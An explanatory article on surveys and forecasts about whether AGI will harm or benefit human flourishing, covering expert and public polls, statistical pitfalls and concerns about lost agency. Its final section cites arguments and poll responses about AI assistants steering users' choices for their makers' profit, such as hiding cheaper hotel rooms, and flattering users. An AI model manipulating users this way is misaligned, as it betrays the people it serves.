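# Forecasts that artificial general intelligence will do more harm than good to human flourishing

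## What it means to forecast that AGI will do more harm than good

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can do. Researchers have polled specialists about how such machines would affect humanity since at least the early 1970s, and pollsters now ask the public similar questions. In the largest survey of AI researchers up to 2023, most respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but many of them also saw a real chance of disaster. Some of the most pessimistic answers in this field are about whether people will keep running their own lives, rather than about income or health.

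Survey researchers seldom ask directly whether AGI will do more harm than good. They ask about AI in general, its effects on one country or over the next twenty years, or the risk of extinction. Most of the results are percentages that look alike but measure different things, so comparing them requires definitions and some arithmetic.

### The terms

People define AGI differently. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) criticizes several definitions. Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, defines AGI as a system that can do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". *A Definition of AGI*, by Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), sets the standard at a well-educated adult and scores machines on ten mental abilities, such as reasoning and long-term memory, but notes that the score does not directly predict automation. The 2026 paper objects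 to both definitions on the grounds that human thinking was never general. That may be right, but it matters little for surveys, because respondents answer using whatever idea of AGI they already have.

Surveys by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, use the term high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which sets a higher bar. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) told respondents that HLMI exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", which includes physical tasks such as wiring a house. Even this explicit definition leaves room for people to imagine different things. Researchers asked about tasks gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047, while those asked about full automation of all occupations, which sounds like nearly the same event, gave a 50% chance by 2116. Grace and colleagues could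 not say what caused the gap.

Flourishing means how well human lives go. Forecasters measure it by life satisfaction, health, wealth, human capacities or survival, and one of these may improve while another gets worse.

Agency is people's ability to make and carry out their own decisions, and someone can lose it while living very comfortably. Suppose a woman lets a very good AI assistant run her affairs. It chooses her job, doctor, flat and most of her meals, and it chooses better than she used to. Ten years later she is healthier and richer, and she would rate her life eight out of ten, so a life satisfaction survey would count her as a success. But she has forgotten how to read a lease, and when she wants to move to another city against the assistant's advice, she cannot manage it.

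Standing is the position people have because the economy, culture and the state depend on their work, choices and consent. When bus drivers strike, the city government listens because the buses stop. If the buses drive themselves, a former driver may have the same income and run his own life well, but the city no longer needs anything from him.

Disempowerment is a lasting loss of humanity's ability to steer its own future, with or without extinction. Surveyors sometimes combine extinction and disempowerment in one question. Grace and colleagues, for example, asked for the chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", so a respondent who expects everyone to die can give the same answer as one who expects people to survive with no say in their future.

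### Four kinds of number

A percentage in a news story about AI and harm may be a share of people, one person's probability, or the median or mean of many people's probabilities. Grace and colleagues found that 68.3% of their respondents thought good outcomes from HLMI more likely than bad. Evan Hubinger, who leads work at Anthropic on keeping AI systems to their intended goals, put the odds of human extinction within the decade above 10%, according to Mondaq's *The Hornet Guide To AGI And AI Risk*. Grace and colleagues' respondents gave a median probability of 5% and a mean of 9% to "extremely bad" outcomes, such as human extinction.

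The remaining kind is the predicted value of a future measurement. A forecaster might predict that 70% of Americans will call themselves satisfied with their lives in 2040 (an invented figure). The 70% is a guess about a poll result, not the probability that something will happen.

Some published figures combine two of these. In the same survey, 38% of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance. Reporting this share of respondents as a "38% chance of catastrophe" would overstate the mean probability they gave more than fourfold.

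The share of people who expect AGI to do more harm than good can differ greatly from the probabilities they assign to that outcome. In a hypothetical poll, 100 respondents each have a private probability that AGI will do more harm than good. A pollster asks whether they expect harm or good, and each names the outcome they consider more likely.

| What the 100 privately think | Share who "expect harm" | Mean probability of harm | Median probability of harm |
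|---|---|---|---|
| 40 people say 55%, 60 people say 5% | 40% | 25% | 5% |
| 40 people say 90%, 60 people say 45% | 40% | 63% | 45% |
| All 100 people say 40% | 0% | 40% | 40% |

The first two groups produce the same headline, "40% expect harm", though one group is fairly relaxed and the other is frightened. That headline fits any mean probability of harm from about 20% (40 people barely over 50%, the rest at zero) to about 70% (40 people certain, the rest just under 50%). Everybody in the last group sees a 40% chance of harm, so nobody in the poll counts as expecting it.

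The table also shows how a median and a mean can differ. The median is the middle answer when all the answers are ordered from lowest to highest, and the mean is the sum of the answers divided by the number of respondents. A minority with very high answers raises the mean without moving the median, which is why the first group's mean is five times its median. The same gap appears in real surveys. On the question about extinction or disempowerment, Grace and colleagues report a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, and a version limited to the next 100 years produced 5% and 14.4%. Both figures are accurate, so a writer can quote the mean to alarm readers or the median to calm them. The median describes the typical respondent, but the mean is the better summary for someone who thinks each respondent is equally likely to be right, because it reflects how high the worried minority's answers are.

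Professional forecasting researchers can also confuse a forecast of expert opinion with the probability of an event. The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which questions the same experts repeatedly. It asked them what share of the panel would, in 2030, pick a "rapid" scenario as the closest match to the state of AI. The average answer was 23%, which the institute first reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress. After readers objected, including the blogger titotal, *Introducing LEAP* was corrected to say that the average expert expected 23% of panelists to choose that scenario. The two figures can differ greatly, because an expert who felt sure that progress would be slow might still expect a fifth of her colleagues to call it rapid.

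### Net harm, and the word "if"

Gross harm is all the harm a thing does. Net harm is that harm minus the benefits, and "net negative" means that the harm is greater. Cars, for example, kill more than a million people a year, but few people want to abolish them. Asking people how much a harm worries them therefore doesn't establish whether they expect harm to exceed benefit. In Grace and colleagues' survey, 71% of respondents thought that AI worsening economic inequality deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern, but over two-thirds leaned towards a good outcome overall. Nearly half of those optimists also gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Someone who thinks a good outcome is likely may still judge AGI to be net negative, if they give more weight to a small chance of extinction than to a large chance of moderate gains.

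Many of the forecasts are also conditional on something else happening first. AI Impacts told its respondents to assume that HLMI will exist at some point and then asked how good or bad it would be. Multiplying such an answer by the chance that the condition comes true gives an unconditional forecast. Someone who gives AGI an 80% chance of arriving this century, and a 30% chance of doing net harm if it does, should put the chance of net harm from AGI this century at 24% (0.8 × 0.3). A sceptic might give AGI only a 10% chance of arriving, but a 90% chance of doing net harm if it does. His unconditional forecast is 9%, which is lower than the first person's even though he thinks AGI would be three times as likely to do net harm if it arrived.

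Other surveys use questions that don't mention AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes a survey wave in which panelists judged AI's overall impact on the United States over the next twenty years, however far the technology gets. The same person could be hopeful in answering that question and bleak in answering one about HLMI without contradicting themselves.

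A forecast conditional on AGI being built becomes unconditional once AGI exists, and by late 2026 people disagreed about whether it did. After OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra in September, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought so too. According to the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), neither man offered a definition or a test. The journalist George Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, judged that AI had met some older definitions years earlier and still failed others. In late November, the AI researcher Yann LeCun replied to Elon Musk's claim that even superintelligence had arrived by saying that cars still could not fully drive themselves, according to NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk,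 AI 'Godfather'* (2026).

### Who answers

In a random sample, chance decides whom the pollster approaches, so the result is evidence about everyone who might have been picked. If 40% of a random sample of 1,000 people give an answer, the figure for the whole population will usually be within about three percentage points of that. A canvass invites people without random sampling and counts whoever chooses to answer. Its results describe only those who replied, and a margin of error can't make them apply to anyone else.

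Grace and colleagues tried to survey everyone who had recently published at six leading AI venues. This is a well-defined population, but only 15% of those contacted, 2,778 people, took part. That response rate is ordinary for a survey of this size and does not by itself make the results wrong, but it leaves room for selection bias, which occurs when the people who answer differ from those who do not. For example, 38% of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance. Among everyone invited, the share could be anywhere from about 6%, if every nonrespondent disagreed, to about 91%, if every nonrespondent agreed. Neither extreme is plausible, but the survey alone is not enough to determine where the true share lies between them.

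Knowing a field is also different from being good at predicting it. Grace and colleagues say their own respondents have, as far as anyone knows, no unusual skill at forecasting. A superforecaster is someone whose forecasts in past tournaments were unusually accurate. The term comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock's work on geopolitical forecasting in the 2010s, in which a small group of volunteers kept beating the rest. Superforecasters earned the name mostly on questions that resolve within a year or so, and no one yet has a record of predicting how AGI affects human lives.

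How a question is asked may affect forecasts more than who answers it. Grace and colleagues cite a study in which college graduates estimated the existential risk from AI, roughly the chance that it destroys humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. Their estimates differed by a factor of almost a million depending on how the researchers asked the question, and were far lower when people first saw the odds of some other rare events.

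### An early survey of experts

When the computer scientist Donald Michie polled 67 colleagues in the early 1970s, about half of those who answered on the risk of machines taking over human affairs called it negligible, and most of the others called it substantial. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a survey from 2012 and 2013 that put the question in numerical terms. The survey was sent to about 549 people in four groups: participants in a conference on the philosophy of AI, participants in two conferences on AGI, members of a Greek association of AI researchers, and the 100 most-cited living authors in the field. It defined high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) more loosely than AI Impacts later would, as a machine able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person.

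Respondents had to assume that HLMI would exist and then divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity. On average they gave 24% to "extremely good", 28% to "on balance good", 17% to neutral, 13% to "on balance bad" and 18% to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". The last two add up to 31%, which is where the often-repeated "one in three" comes from. The response rate was coincidentally also 31%, or 170 replies.

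The 31% is the mean of conditional probabilities given by survey respondents, and it depended heavily on who replied. Participants in the AGI conferences gave the two bad outcomes a combined probability of 36%, while the most-cited authors gave 21%. But 65% of the AGI group replied, compared with 29% of the most-cited authors and 10% of the Greek researchers, who were the least worried. Weighting the groups by invitations instead of replies lowers the figure to about 25%.

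Müller and Bostrom worried about bias. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a famous critic of AI, refused to take part and told them the questionnaire itself was biased. They contacted 28 people who had not replied again and got three more answers. They compared only the predicted dates for HLMI in those answers, so the check did not cover the estimates of harm. They also wrote that they had aimed to gauge perceptions rather than produce well-founded predictions.

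The security company Sophos' *1 in 5 experts believe artificial intelligence will pose an existential threat* (2015) omitted that caution and reported the average probabilities as head counts, with just under a third of the experts thinking the outcome would be bad and a fifth thinking it would be extremely bad. Neither count can be derived from the published averages. For example, the mean probability of existential catastrophe would have been the same if all 170 respondents had answered 18%, in which case none of them would have expected a catastrophe.

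## Polls of the public and of AI experts on the next twenty years

Opinion polls show how many respondents gave each answer, which the averages that Müller and Bostrom published do not. Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares a poll of the public with a poll of specialists. The center, a nonpartisan polling organization, surveyed 5,410 American adults in August 2024 and 1,013 AI experts between August and October. The adults belong to a standing panel that the center recruits by writing to randomly chosen home addresses. The experts lived in the United States and had presented or published at one of 21 AI conferences in 2023 or 2024.

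Both groups said whether they expected AI's impact on the U.S. over the next twenty years to be positive, negative, or equally positive and negative. Of the experts, 56% expected a positive impact, compared with 17% of the public.

| | Positive | Equally positive and negative | Negative | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adults | 17% | 33% | 35% | 16% |
| US men | 22% | 34% | 32% | 12% |
| US women | 12% | 32% | 37% | 19% |
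| AI experts | 56% | 23% | 15% | 6% |
| Male experts | 63% | 19% | 12% | 6% |
| Female experts | 36% | 36% | 23% | 5% |
| Experts at colleges and universities | 55% | 22% | 17% | 6% |
| Experts at private companies | 63% | 22% | 10% | 4% |

"Equally positive and negative" amounts to a forecast of no net effect, so this question comes close to measuring expected net harm. Twice as many Americans expected net harm as net benefit, but those expecting harm were only about a third of the public, and nearly as many thought the good and the bad would be equal. Among experts, those expecting benefit outnumbered those expecting harm by almost four to one.

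The question is about AI rather than AGI, and respondents did not have to assume that AGI would arrive. Earlier in the questionnaire, Pew Research Center told the public that AI "is designed to learn tasks that humans typically do", and gave recognizing speech or pictures as examples. The resulting percentage may combine answers from people who pictured twenty more years of dictation software and photo tagging with answers from people who pictured machines that could do everyone's job.

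The widest split among the experts is between men and women, at 27 percentage points. Because 74% of the experts were men, giving men and women equal weight would lower the positive share from 56% to about 50%. That would still be well above the public's share, since even the female experts were three times as likely as women in general to expect a positive impact. The survey doesn't explain the gap between male and female experts. One possible reason is that women in the sample more often study AI's effects on society than build AI systems, but the published tables don't break down specialty by sex.

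Employer matters much less. People who work for companies have an obvious interest in believing that AI will do good, but they were only eight points more hopeful than people at universities. With roughly 210 company employees and 670 university staff and students, this gap would only just exceed what chance could produce in random samples. But university researchers also depend on AI for their careers, so the comparison can't show how much self-interest affects both groups' answers.

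Half of the experts were Asian. In the survey of the public, English-speaking Asian adults were the only racial or ethnic group in which more people expected a positive impact (31%) than a negative one (19%). This could explain part of the gap between experts and the public, but it can't explain most of it, because 31% is still far below the experts' 56%.

### Could the experts who replied be unusually hopeful?

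The center's researchers listed 8,377 people from the 21 conferences and invited the 7,933 whose email addresses they found. Of those invited, 1,013 (12.8%) completed the survey. If hopeful people were more likely to respond, the 56% overstates how hopeful the whole list was.

A little algebra shows how much keener they would have to have been. Call anyone who would choose a positive answer an optimist. Let *q* be the share of optimists among everyone invited, and *p* their share among those who replied, which is 0.56. Let *k* be the number of times as likely an optimist was to reply as anyone else. Among the replies, the ratio of optimists to others equals their ratio on the full list multiplied by *k*:

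p / (1 − p) = k × q / (1 − q)

Rearranging gives

k = [p / (1 − p)] ÷ [q / (1 − q)]

If only 40% of the people invited were optimists, they would have to have been about 1.9 times as likely to respond as everyone else (*k* = (0.56 / 0.44) ÷ (0.40 / 0.60) ≈ 1.9). For the true share of optimists to be as low as the public's 17%, *k* would have to be about 6.2. Each group's response rate can be calculated from these ratios and the overall response rate of 12.8%.

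| True share of optimists among those invited | Optimists who replied | Others who replied | *k* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72% | 10% | 20% | 0.5 |
| 56% | 12.8% | 12.8% | 1 |
| 40% | 17.9% | 9.4% | 1.9 |
| 17% | 42% | 6.8% | 6.2 |

The 40% row is believable, because people enjoy talking about work they believe in, and response rates of 18% and 9% would not be a surprising difference in an email survey. The 17% row is much harder to believe, because it requires 42% of optimists to have answered an unsolicited email that only 7% of their colleagues answered. Gaps that large can occur between separate groups. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, participants in the AGI conferences were 6.5 times as likely to reply as the Greek researchers. But those groups differed greatly in how much they cared about the subject, whereas everyone on Pew Research Center's list had recently presented or published at an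 AI conference.

So nonresponse is unlikely to explain why these experts were more hopeful than the public. The claim that most of them expected a positive impact is much weaker, because the true share would be 50% if optimists were only about 1.3 times as likely to reply as the others. The center's 3.1-point margin of error for experts covers only chance, and a modest difference in willingness to reply could shift the result by far more. Nonresponse could also have made the experts look less optimistic than they were. If worried experts were twice as likely to reply as optimists, 72% of those on the list were optimists.

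A similar calculation compares only optimists and pessimists. Positive replies outnumbered negative ones by 56 to 15, so optimists would have had to be about 3.7 times as likely to reply as pessimists for the two groups to be equal on the full list. Among women, the ratio was 36 to 23, so optimists would have had to be only about 1.6 times as likely to reply. The optimists' lead among female experts is therefore fairly fragile.

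The way the researchers recruited experts could have biased the survey in either direction. Their first 600 invitations, sent in August, produced very few completed interviews. They paused until the autumn term, rewrote the invitation to stress the topic, and offered a $25 gift card after testing it on 400 people. Stressing the topic probably attracts people with strong hopes or fears about AI. A gift card should attract people who don't care much either way, perhaps especially students, who made up 40% of the final expert sample.

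This arithmetic treats the 7,933 people invited as the whole population, and a different choice of conferences would have produced a different population. The center's list ranges from the large research conference NeurIPS to meetings on AI ethics and the AI in Finance Summit New York. The positive share might have been lower with more ethics meetings or higher with more trade shows. Only 4% of the experts worked for nonprofit organizations and 2% for government, so the survey offers little evidence about either group. It also leaves out anyone who avoided or left AI because they thought it would do harm. In Pew Research Center's *Why and how we compared the public’s views of artificial intelligence*, the researcher Brian Kennedy says that the answers represent only the experts who gave them, because no definitive source describes the makeup of the field.

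The survey of the public also has a response problem, which at first sight looks worse than the expert survey's. In August 2024, 91% of the panelists the center approached took part. But only 11% of the households it had originally contacted answered the recruitment survey, 73% of those respondents agreed to join the panel, and 40% of those who joined were still active. Multiplying these rates gives a cumulative response rate of 3%, a quarter of the experts' rate.

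The survey of the public still represents its population better than the survey of experts represents theirs. Members of the public joined the panel to answer surveys on many subjects, so their feelings about AI had less influence on whether they ended up in the sample. The researchers also know the makeup of the adult population, so they can adjust the public's results by age, sex, education, party, internet use and several other characteristics. They have no such benchmarks for AI experts and left those answers unadjusted.

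### What the experts were hopeful about

Pew Research Center asked about AI's impact on ten specific areas as well as on the U.S. overall, with each half of the respondents answering about five. The experts were most hopeful about medical care, where 84% expected a positive impact, compared with 44% of the public. Next came how people do their jobs (73% of experts and 23% of the public), the economy (69% and 21%) and schools (61% and 24%).

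Among experts, 61% expected AI to have a negative effect on elections and only 11% expected a positive one, while 50% of the public expected a negative effect. For the news people get, 56% of experts and 51% of the public expected harm. About twice as many experts expected AI to damage personal relationships as expected it to improve them. So many of the people who forecast a richer and healthier country also forecast worse elections, which are one of the main ways a state depends on its citizens' consent. People can therefore rate AI's overall effect as positive while expecting citizens to lose standing.

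Most experts (74%) thought it extremely or very likely that AI would make people more productive over the next twenty years, but only 22% thought it that likely to make them happier, and 35% thought greater happiness unlikely. The public was sceptical of both, with 17% expecting more productivity and 6% more happiness. If flourishing is measured by life satisfaction, some of the 56% may not be forecasting that people will flourish.

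Experts and the public sometimes agree about what will happen but differ about whether it is good. In both groups, 73% expected fewer jobs for cashiers and about 60% expected fewer for journalists. Yet 56% of the public and only 25% of experts were extremely or very concerned about AI causing job losses. Part of this gap is a factual disagreement, since 64% of the public expected fewer jobs overall, compared with 39% of experts. But experts were much more likely than the public to expect losses among truck drivers (62% against 33%) and lawyers (38% against 23%). Experts may be less worried because they expect displaced workers to find something better, or because they don't expect to be displaced themselves.

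Similar majorities of the public (55%) and the experts (57%) wanted more control over how AI is used in their own lives. But 51% of the experts thought AI would someday be good enough that they would trust it to make important decisions for them, while 63% of the public said it never would be. These answers bear on agency but are hard to score, because choosing to rely on a machine is itself a decision. Elon University surveyed experts more directly about the loss of agency.

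### What "somewhat likely" can mean

Respondents to the 2024 surveys also rated how likely AI was to "cause major harm to humans" in the next twenty years, choosing among phrases instead of giving a probability.

| | Extremely likely | Very likely | Somewhat likely | Not too likely | Not at all likely | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adults | 15% | 20% | 32% | 15% | 3% | 14% |
| AI experts | 6% | 14% | 30% | 38% | 8% | 4% |

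Pew Research Center's summary counts only the people who called major harm "extremely" or "very" likely, which is 35% of Americans and 20% of the experts. Adding those who chose the vague answer "somewhat likely" raises the totals to 67% of Americans and half of the experts.

"Somewhat likely" means different things to different people. One person may use it for a 15% chance that ought to worry people, and another for slightly better than even odds. Some people probably pick it because it is the middle of five answers and they have no strong view. Suppose, for illustration, that "extremely likely" means 90%, "very likely" 75%, "not too likely" 10% and "not at all likely" 1%, and that people who weren't sure are excluded. The public's average probability of major harm is then about 43% if "somewhat likely" means 20% and about 58% if it means 60%, so the same answers can put major harm below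 or above even odds. The experts' average rises from about 27% to about 39% under the same change.

The polls show which group gives higher estimates more reliably than they show how high those estimates are. Among people who gave a definite answer, the public leaned towards higher likelihoods at every step of the scale, so its average is higher whatever numbers the phrases stand for, as long as both groups use the phrases in the same way. But the groups may use them differently. An engineer who works with failure rates could call a 5% chance of disaster "somewhat likely", while her neighbour might save the phrase for things he half expects to happen.

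"Major harm" is vague as well, since both fraud on a huge scale and human extinction would qualify. It also means gross harm, before any benefits are subtracted. Among the experts, 50% called major harm at least somewhat likely and 56% expected AI's overall impact to be positive, so at least 6% must have done both, and the true overlap could be much larger. It would therefore be a mistake to report the 67% as the share of Americans who expect AI to do more harm than good.

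### The public in 2026

*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a February 2026 survey of 5,119 adults from the same panel. Of these, 40% expected AI to have a negative impact on society over the next twenty years, 16% expected a positive one, 31% expected an equal mix, and 13% were unsure. Respondents were less pessimistic about their own lives, with 31% expecting a negative impact and 23% a positive one.

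The negative share had risen by five points since 2024, nearly all of it in "very negative" answers, which went from 15% to 20%. The positive answers hardly moved. Each survey has a margin of error of 1.6 points, so the rise is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is weak evidence that Americans as a whole became more pessimistic, because the wording also changed. The 2024 question was about AI's impact on "the U.S.", and the 2026 question was about its impact on "society". Someone might think AI will help America compete with China and still expect it to make society lonelier and more dishonest. The 2026 questionnaire also dropped the description of AI as software that learns tasks such as recognizing speech.

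The breakdown by age is more informative.

| Age | Negative for "the U.S.", 2024 | Negative for "society", 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 31% | 48% |
| 30–49 | 35% | 39% |
| 50–64 | 40% | 38% |
| 65 and over | 31% | 35% |

Among adults under 30, the negative share rose by 17 points and the positive share fell from 21% to 14%. The negative share moved by no more than four points in any other age group. If the new wording had made everyone's answers more negative, it should have affected people in their fifties too, but their answers barely changed. The word "society" could conceivably strike young people differently from their parents, but it seems more likely that most of the rise came from young people becoming more pessimistic. The margins of error for adults under 30 are a little over four points in each year, so the rise is too large to be noise.

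Inexperience with AI does not explain young adults' pessimism about it. Gottfried and colleagues found that 66% of people under 30 use AI chatbots, compared with 23% of those aged 65 and over. In the whole sample, people who had heard a lot about AI were somewhat more likely than those who had heard a little to expect a positive impact on society (20% against 13%), and about equally likely to expect a negative one (39% against 41%). The main drop with familiarity was in the share who weren't sure. Even the people who had heard the most about AI were far less hopeful than the experts surveyed in 2024, so hearing more about it would probably not close the gap.

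Expectations also differ by income and sex, and income groups differ more about their own prospects than about society's. Among adults with high family incomes, 34% expected AI to be good for them personally and 24% expected it to be bad. Among those with low incomes, 17% expected good and 32% bad. Men were almost evenly split about their own lives, while about twice as many women expected harm as benefit. These answers are consistent with a future in which the gains go mostly to people who are already doing well, though a survey can't show whether the respondents are right. Every income group expected more harm than good for society as a whole, as did both Republicans (37% negative, 19% positive) and Democrats (43% negative, 14% positive).

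The personal questions in 2024 and 2026 offered different answers, so comparing them doesn't show whether people became less worried about themselves. In 2024, 43% of the public said that more use of AI was likelier to harm than benefit them, and in 2026, 31% expected a negative personal impact. The 2024 question offered only harm, benefit and "not sure". In 2026 respondents could also say that the impact would be equally positive and negative, and 27% did. Many of them would presumably have picked a side, or "not sure", without that option. The share who expected to benefit was almost the same in both years, at 24% and 23%.

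These results are all American, so they can't show whether people elsewhere are equally pessimistic. They also depend on what respondents understand AI to mean. When the researchers asked people in 2026 what kind of AI first comes to mind, the most common answer was chatbots (29%), and only 8% mentioned robots or science fiction, the category closest to AGI. People may imagine something different when they look twenty years ahead, though the researchers didn't ask them to.

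## Surveys on human agency and other capacities in 2035

Lee Rainie and Janna Anderson of Elon University have asked experts and the public whether AI will leave people less able to act for themselves. They have canvassed experts about digital life for two decades, in partnership with Pew Research Center until 2023. Their fullest results on agency are in *Being Human in 2035*, a report from Elon's Imagining the Digital Future Center, which Rainie directs and Anderson co-founded. Between late December 2024 and the start of February 2025, they invited more than 2,000 people to take part, including engineers, executives, officials, activists and academics in fields from law to neuroscience. At least one question was answered by 301 people, and each multiple-choice question by about 250 to 260.

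The experts judged how AI would change twelve human traits by 2035, compared with before people had advanced AI tools. For individual agency, which the questionnaire defined as "the ability to act independently in the world", 44% expected more negative change than positive and 29% expected the reverse. The experts also leaned negative on deep thinking, social and emotional intelligence, confidence in one's own abilities, trust in shared values, mental well-being, empathy and moral judgment, sense of purpose, and metacognition (thinking about one's own thinking). They leaned positive on the other three.

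In July 2025 the researchers asked a random sample of 1,005 US adults about the same twelve traits. Respondents leaned negative on all of them, according to the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Methodology and topline findings* (2025).

| Trait | Experts: more negative | Experts: more positive | Public: more negative | Public: more positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual agency | 44% | 29% | 49% | 11% |
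| Social and emotional intelligence | 50% | 14% | 55% | 9% |
| Curiosity and capacity to learn | 29% | 42% | 38% | 24% |
| Decision-making and problem-solving | 30% | 40% | 48% | 16% |
| Innovative thinking and creativity | 30% | 39% | 45% | 17% |

Respondents could also answer that they expected equal amounts of good and bad change, expected little change, or didn't know. Some summaries of the results are therefore too strong. The Imagining the Digital Future Center reported that "most of these experts" expected mostly negative change in nine areas, but at most half of them chose the negative answer for any one trait.

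Experts were much less pessimistic about agency than about some other traits. Negative answers outnumbered positive ones by 15 percentage points for agency, compared with 36 for social and emotional intelligence and 38 for trust in shared values. Only 16% of experts expected equal good and bad change in agency, the lowest share for any trait, so they were unusually divided about it. The Imagining the Digital Future Center (2025) compared the two surveys and listed agency among the traits on which experts and the public were about equally concerned. That is a fair description of the negative answers, but experts were more than twice as likely as the public to expect agency to improve.

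Some of the disagreement may come from the word "independently". A man who speaks no Japanese can use an AI translator to rent a flat in Osaka without help from anyone he knows. He relies less on other people but more on software, and the question doesn't specify which kind of independence counts.

A similar ambiguity may explain why the experts expected better decision-making but less agency. If AI helps people choose better medical treatments, their decisions improve even if they can no longer make them without it. The public, by contrast, leaned as negative on decision-making as on most other traits. A separate survey, reported in Project Liberty Institute's *People Aren't Convinced AI Will Make Us Better Humans* (2025), found Americans negative about AI's effect on problem-solving, hard decisions, creativity and relationships, though somewhat less so on the first two.

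### Why the overall verdict was mixed

Both groups also judged AI's overall effect on "the essence of being human". Among the public, 41% expected a fairly equal mix of changes for better and worse, 25% expected mostly changes for the worse and 9% mostly changes for the better. Among the experts, 50% expected an equal mix, 23% mostly worse and 16% mostly better. The question differed slightly between the two questionnaires, although the Elon researchers called them identical. The experts were asked about AI "and related technologies", and the public about large language models (LLMs), the software behind chatbots. One in five members of the public said they didn't know, compared with one in twenty experts. When those people are excluded, about half of each group expected an equal mix.

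Among the public, negative answers outnumbered positive ones on all twelve traits but were a majority on only three, which partly explains why the public still called the overall effect mixed. The published percentages add up to an average of about 5.6 negative answers, 1.6 positive answers and 4.8 other answers per American. Someone who answered that way could easily choose "fairly equal" for the overall effect, especially if they cared most about the traits they expected to improve.

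The overall question also came before the list of traits, so respondents answered it before considering trust, empathy and the other traits one by one. It was about "most people in the world", and covered what people value and how they see themselves as well as what they can do. An American who worries about her neighbours' attention spans might still think AI tutors would greatly help children in places without enough teachers.

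Opinion was mixed but leaned negative. Among members of the public who picked a side, those expecting worse outnumbered those expecting better by almost three to one. Among experts, the ratio was about three to two.

As in Pew Research Center's questions about personal impact, the number who pick a side depends on the answers offered. In the 2025 poll, 42% of the public expected mostly negative change in people's identity, meaning and purpose, and 9% expected mostly positive change. In May 2026, Rainie and Anderson (2026), in *Human Purpose in Peril*, asked Americans to choose between a statement that AI will undermine purpose by replacing people in most tasks and one that it will help people find greater purpose by freeing them from routine. The first was chosen by 64% and the second by 36%. Much of the change probably comes from the lack of a middle answer, although the statements also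 differ from the earlier question in other ways.

People with more education were more worried about AI's effects on human capacities. In the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Public fears about the impact of AI systems* (2025), Rainie called this a surprise, since graduates are usually keener on new technology. He guessed that they might fear for white-collar jobs, but the pollsters didn't ask for reasons.

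### How individuals might lose agency

Annette Markham, a professor of media literacy at Utrecht University, argued in an essay published by the Imagining the Digital Future Center that people who routinely hand analysis to AI will get worse at processing information unaided, because they will no longer practise. The loss could reinforce itself, since someone who has forgotten how to compare two mortgages has to ask the assistant again and so gets no practice.

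Surveys provide some support for the delegation half of this argument. Rainie and Anderson's 2026 poll found that 51% of LLM users felt they were being lazy or taking shortcuts at least some of the time, and 39% said they were becoming too dependent on LLMs for answers instead of thinking for themselves. In another survey, reported by the Elon News Network (2026), 95% of college faculty feared that generative AI would make students rely on it too much. But these results don't measure whether anyone's skills have declined. To show that, researchers would have to test people without the tool and compare them with similar people who had used it less.

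People's fear of dependence is also a poor guide to how dependent they are. The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs and their independent thinking to AI* describes an online survey of 51,993 Americans that the AI company Anthropic commissioned in late 2025. Losing the ability to think for oneself was the second most common worry, at 56%. About one in five people with this worry said they would struggle if AI disappeared tomorrow, compared with roughly a third of those without it. So more than half of those who said they would struggle did not share the fear.

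Anthropic took this to mean that the fear is mostly theoretical. It could also mean that people who fear dependence avoid it because their fear leads them to use AI less. Struggling without AI also doesn't prove that someone has lost skill. An accountant who takes on twice as many clients because of AI would struggle without it even if she were as good at accounting as before.

Other arguments are about who designs the tools. Lior Zalmanson, a professor at Tel Aviv University, described a "paradox of control", in which users feel that they are commanding a perfect servant while the companies behind it gain control over their choices. Christopher Savage, a telecommunications lawyer, accepted in 2022 that AI could help people make rational decisions in their own interest, but suspected that most systems would come from organizations that want to steer people's decisions instead. For example,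 a travel assistant might recommend hotels that pay a commission and never show the user a cheaper room.

The evidence that AI steers people's choices is thinner. In Rainie and Anderson's 2026 poll, 22% of LLM users said they had felt manipulated. If steering works best when people don't notice it, this figure misses the most successful cases. It may also include people who found a chatbot's flattery irritating and ignored its advice. Companies almost certainly have a motive to steer their customers, but these polls can't show how far AI changes people's choices. Zalmanson's prediction that AI will be people's main way of perceiving the world by 2035 is conjecture.

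People may also give up decisions simply because it is easier. Paul Jones, an emeritus professor of information science, pointed out in 2022 that people can override the default settings of search engines but mostly don't. He expected the same to happen with other automated help, since each good result makes people trust the next one more. Vint Cerf, one of the inventors of the internet's basic protocols and a vice president at Google, likewise warned in an essay for the Imagining the Digital Future Center that ease of use could lead people to rely on such tools uncritically.

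The share of US adults who had used an LLM in the past week rose from 52% in early 2025 to 65% in May 2026. Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’* describes a survey in which 67% of people who used AI companions had consulted them about health and lifestyle, 41% about money and 11% about how to vote. These figures are good evidence that people find AI advice convenient, but people can ask for advice without obeying it. Many LLM users in the 2026 poll said bots had taught them new things or given them better advice than their friends and family might have, which could just as well increase their agency.

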